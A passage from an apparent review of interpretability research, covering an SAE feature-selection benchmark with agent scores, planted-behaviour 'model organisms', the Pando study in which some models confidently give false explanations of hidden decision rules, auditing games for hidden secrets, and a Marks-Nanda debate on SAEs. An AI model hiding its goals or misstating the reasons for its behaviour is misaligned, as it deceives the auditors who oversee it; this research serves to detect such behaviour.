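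The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The benchmark holds out a reference feature chosen by experts, the texts that test the submission, and the prompts for steering. It gives three scores:

- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept. If $r$ is the agent's feature's average position among all features, ordered by activation, and $r_e$ the reference feature's position, the score is $100 \times 2r_e/(r + r_e)$. An agent whose feature is 30th when the reference is 10th gets 50.
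- **Selectivity** is $100 \times (2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)$, so guessing scores 0.
- **Steering** is the increase in the concept's presence in the model's answers, compared with no steering or a random direction, whichever is higher. The maximum is 100.

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
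| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three agents are effectively tied. Their selectivity is close to the experts', but their features steer only about half as well. The agents saw only activations and had no way to test steering, though Tan and colleagues treat the gap as a weakness of the agents. AxBench had already shown that features chosen for detection often steer poorly. At least one reference feature, the one for cats, came from a public collection of features for steering.

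The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are better evidence of a weakness. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had been more active on its English control text (4.5) than on the Portuguese text (3.8). It did reject a supposed cat feature after finding it more active on "Copycat killer" (44.0) than on sentences about cats (32.9).

### How much depends on the planted behaviour

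Researchers test interpretability methods on models with planted behaviours because they know what the methods should find. But how they plant a behaviour can make the test too easy. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that training had biased one model's hidden vectors towards its secret, which made tools that examine its internals unrealistically effective.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 61 small models. The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but how well internal tools revealed the habit still varied widely between training methods. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers had worked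 it into the model's original training data than when they had added it afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

Another problem is that an investigator can succeed just by asking the model, if it explains its own behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B. Each version makes decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some versions explain their rule correctly, some have no training in explaining it, and some confidently give a false rule. The investigator sees ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicts the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions in percent.

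| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: vote among matching rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

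Only the gradient methods, including RelP from the work on circuits, helped in all three conditions. They measure how much each fact affects the decision, whereas SAE features mostly show which facts are present in the input. When Zhong and colleagues used each method's scores to pick out the facts in the rule, the gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while SAEs had about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

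The gains are small even for gradients. The last row comes from a simple program that takes a vote among decision rules that fit the ten examples, without using the model's internals. It does about as well as ordinary gradients, but it has the form of the rule built in, an advantage a real auditor would not have.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour, none of it planted, in models' answers to mostly real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B claimed that the call `randomNum(10, 2)` in a user's code returns values from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

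These experiments provide a test for interpretability tools, in which a second agent reads the original conversation and predicts whether a given edit changes the behaviour. The agent can consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15 points.

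None of the three tools helped the agent. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed its AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with predictors from three companies and on a second target model.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model is hiding the word "gold", a feature for gold may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt among many other things, so it stands out less. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

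The test does not allow interventions on the model, such as steering or activation patching, because they would come close to running the experiment itself. The test also covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain. Auditors most need internal tools when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model suspects it is being evaluated.

Defenders of these tools often say they are for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente's team had used its tool to suggest hypotheses. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen's team described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause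 was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Still, the result suggests that a tool should have to outperform a language model's guesses before anyone claims it helps with discovery.

### A problem for SAEs or for interpretability?

After Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority, Marks and Neel Nanda publicly debated what to conclude when SAEs lose to other methods. If the winning method doesn't study the model's internals, as with semantic search in the auditing game, Marks concludes that interpretability as a whole is less needed than he had thought. If the winner is another interpretability method, he thinks less of SAEs and more of that method. He usually treats a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline, because someone who only wants a classifier doesn't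 use the direction the probe finds. He counts poor reconstruction and unclear features as evidence against SAEs in particular. He also thought researchers had chosen tasks on which interpretability was never likely to be useful.

Nanda replied that his view rested on more than one experiment, and that the few successes of SAEs seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He also argued that detecting harmful intent is a useful task, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. He agreed that the tasks could be better chosen, and was especially interested in debugging tasks, partly because of the auditing game.

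Later results give each of them some support. Gradients helped in Pando where SAEs did not, and natural-language autoencoders succeeded in some runs of the auditing game where SAEs failed, which suggests a problem with SAEs. But prompting tools outperformed every internal tool in AuditBench, and all three internal tools failed on natural behaviour. Marks is a co-author of both studies. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still describe giving agents exceptional gains with such tools as an open challenge.

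Nanda and Marks also differed on how much discovery matters. Nanda thought most of the interesting uses of SAEs were in discovery, and leaned towards making it a central focus of the field. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery. He expected more from cases where researchers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, they may want to know whether a model gives the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts the user will think is correct. These answers are the same whenever the user is right, so ordinary examples can't train a probe to distinguish them. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.
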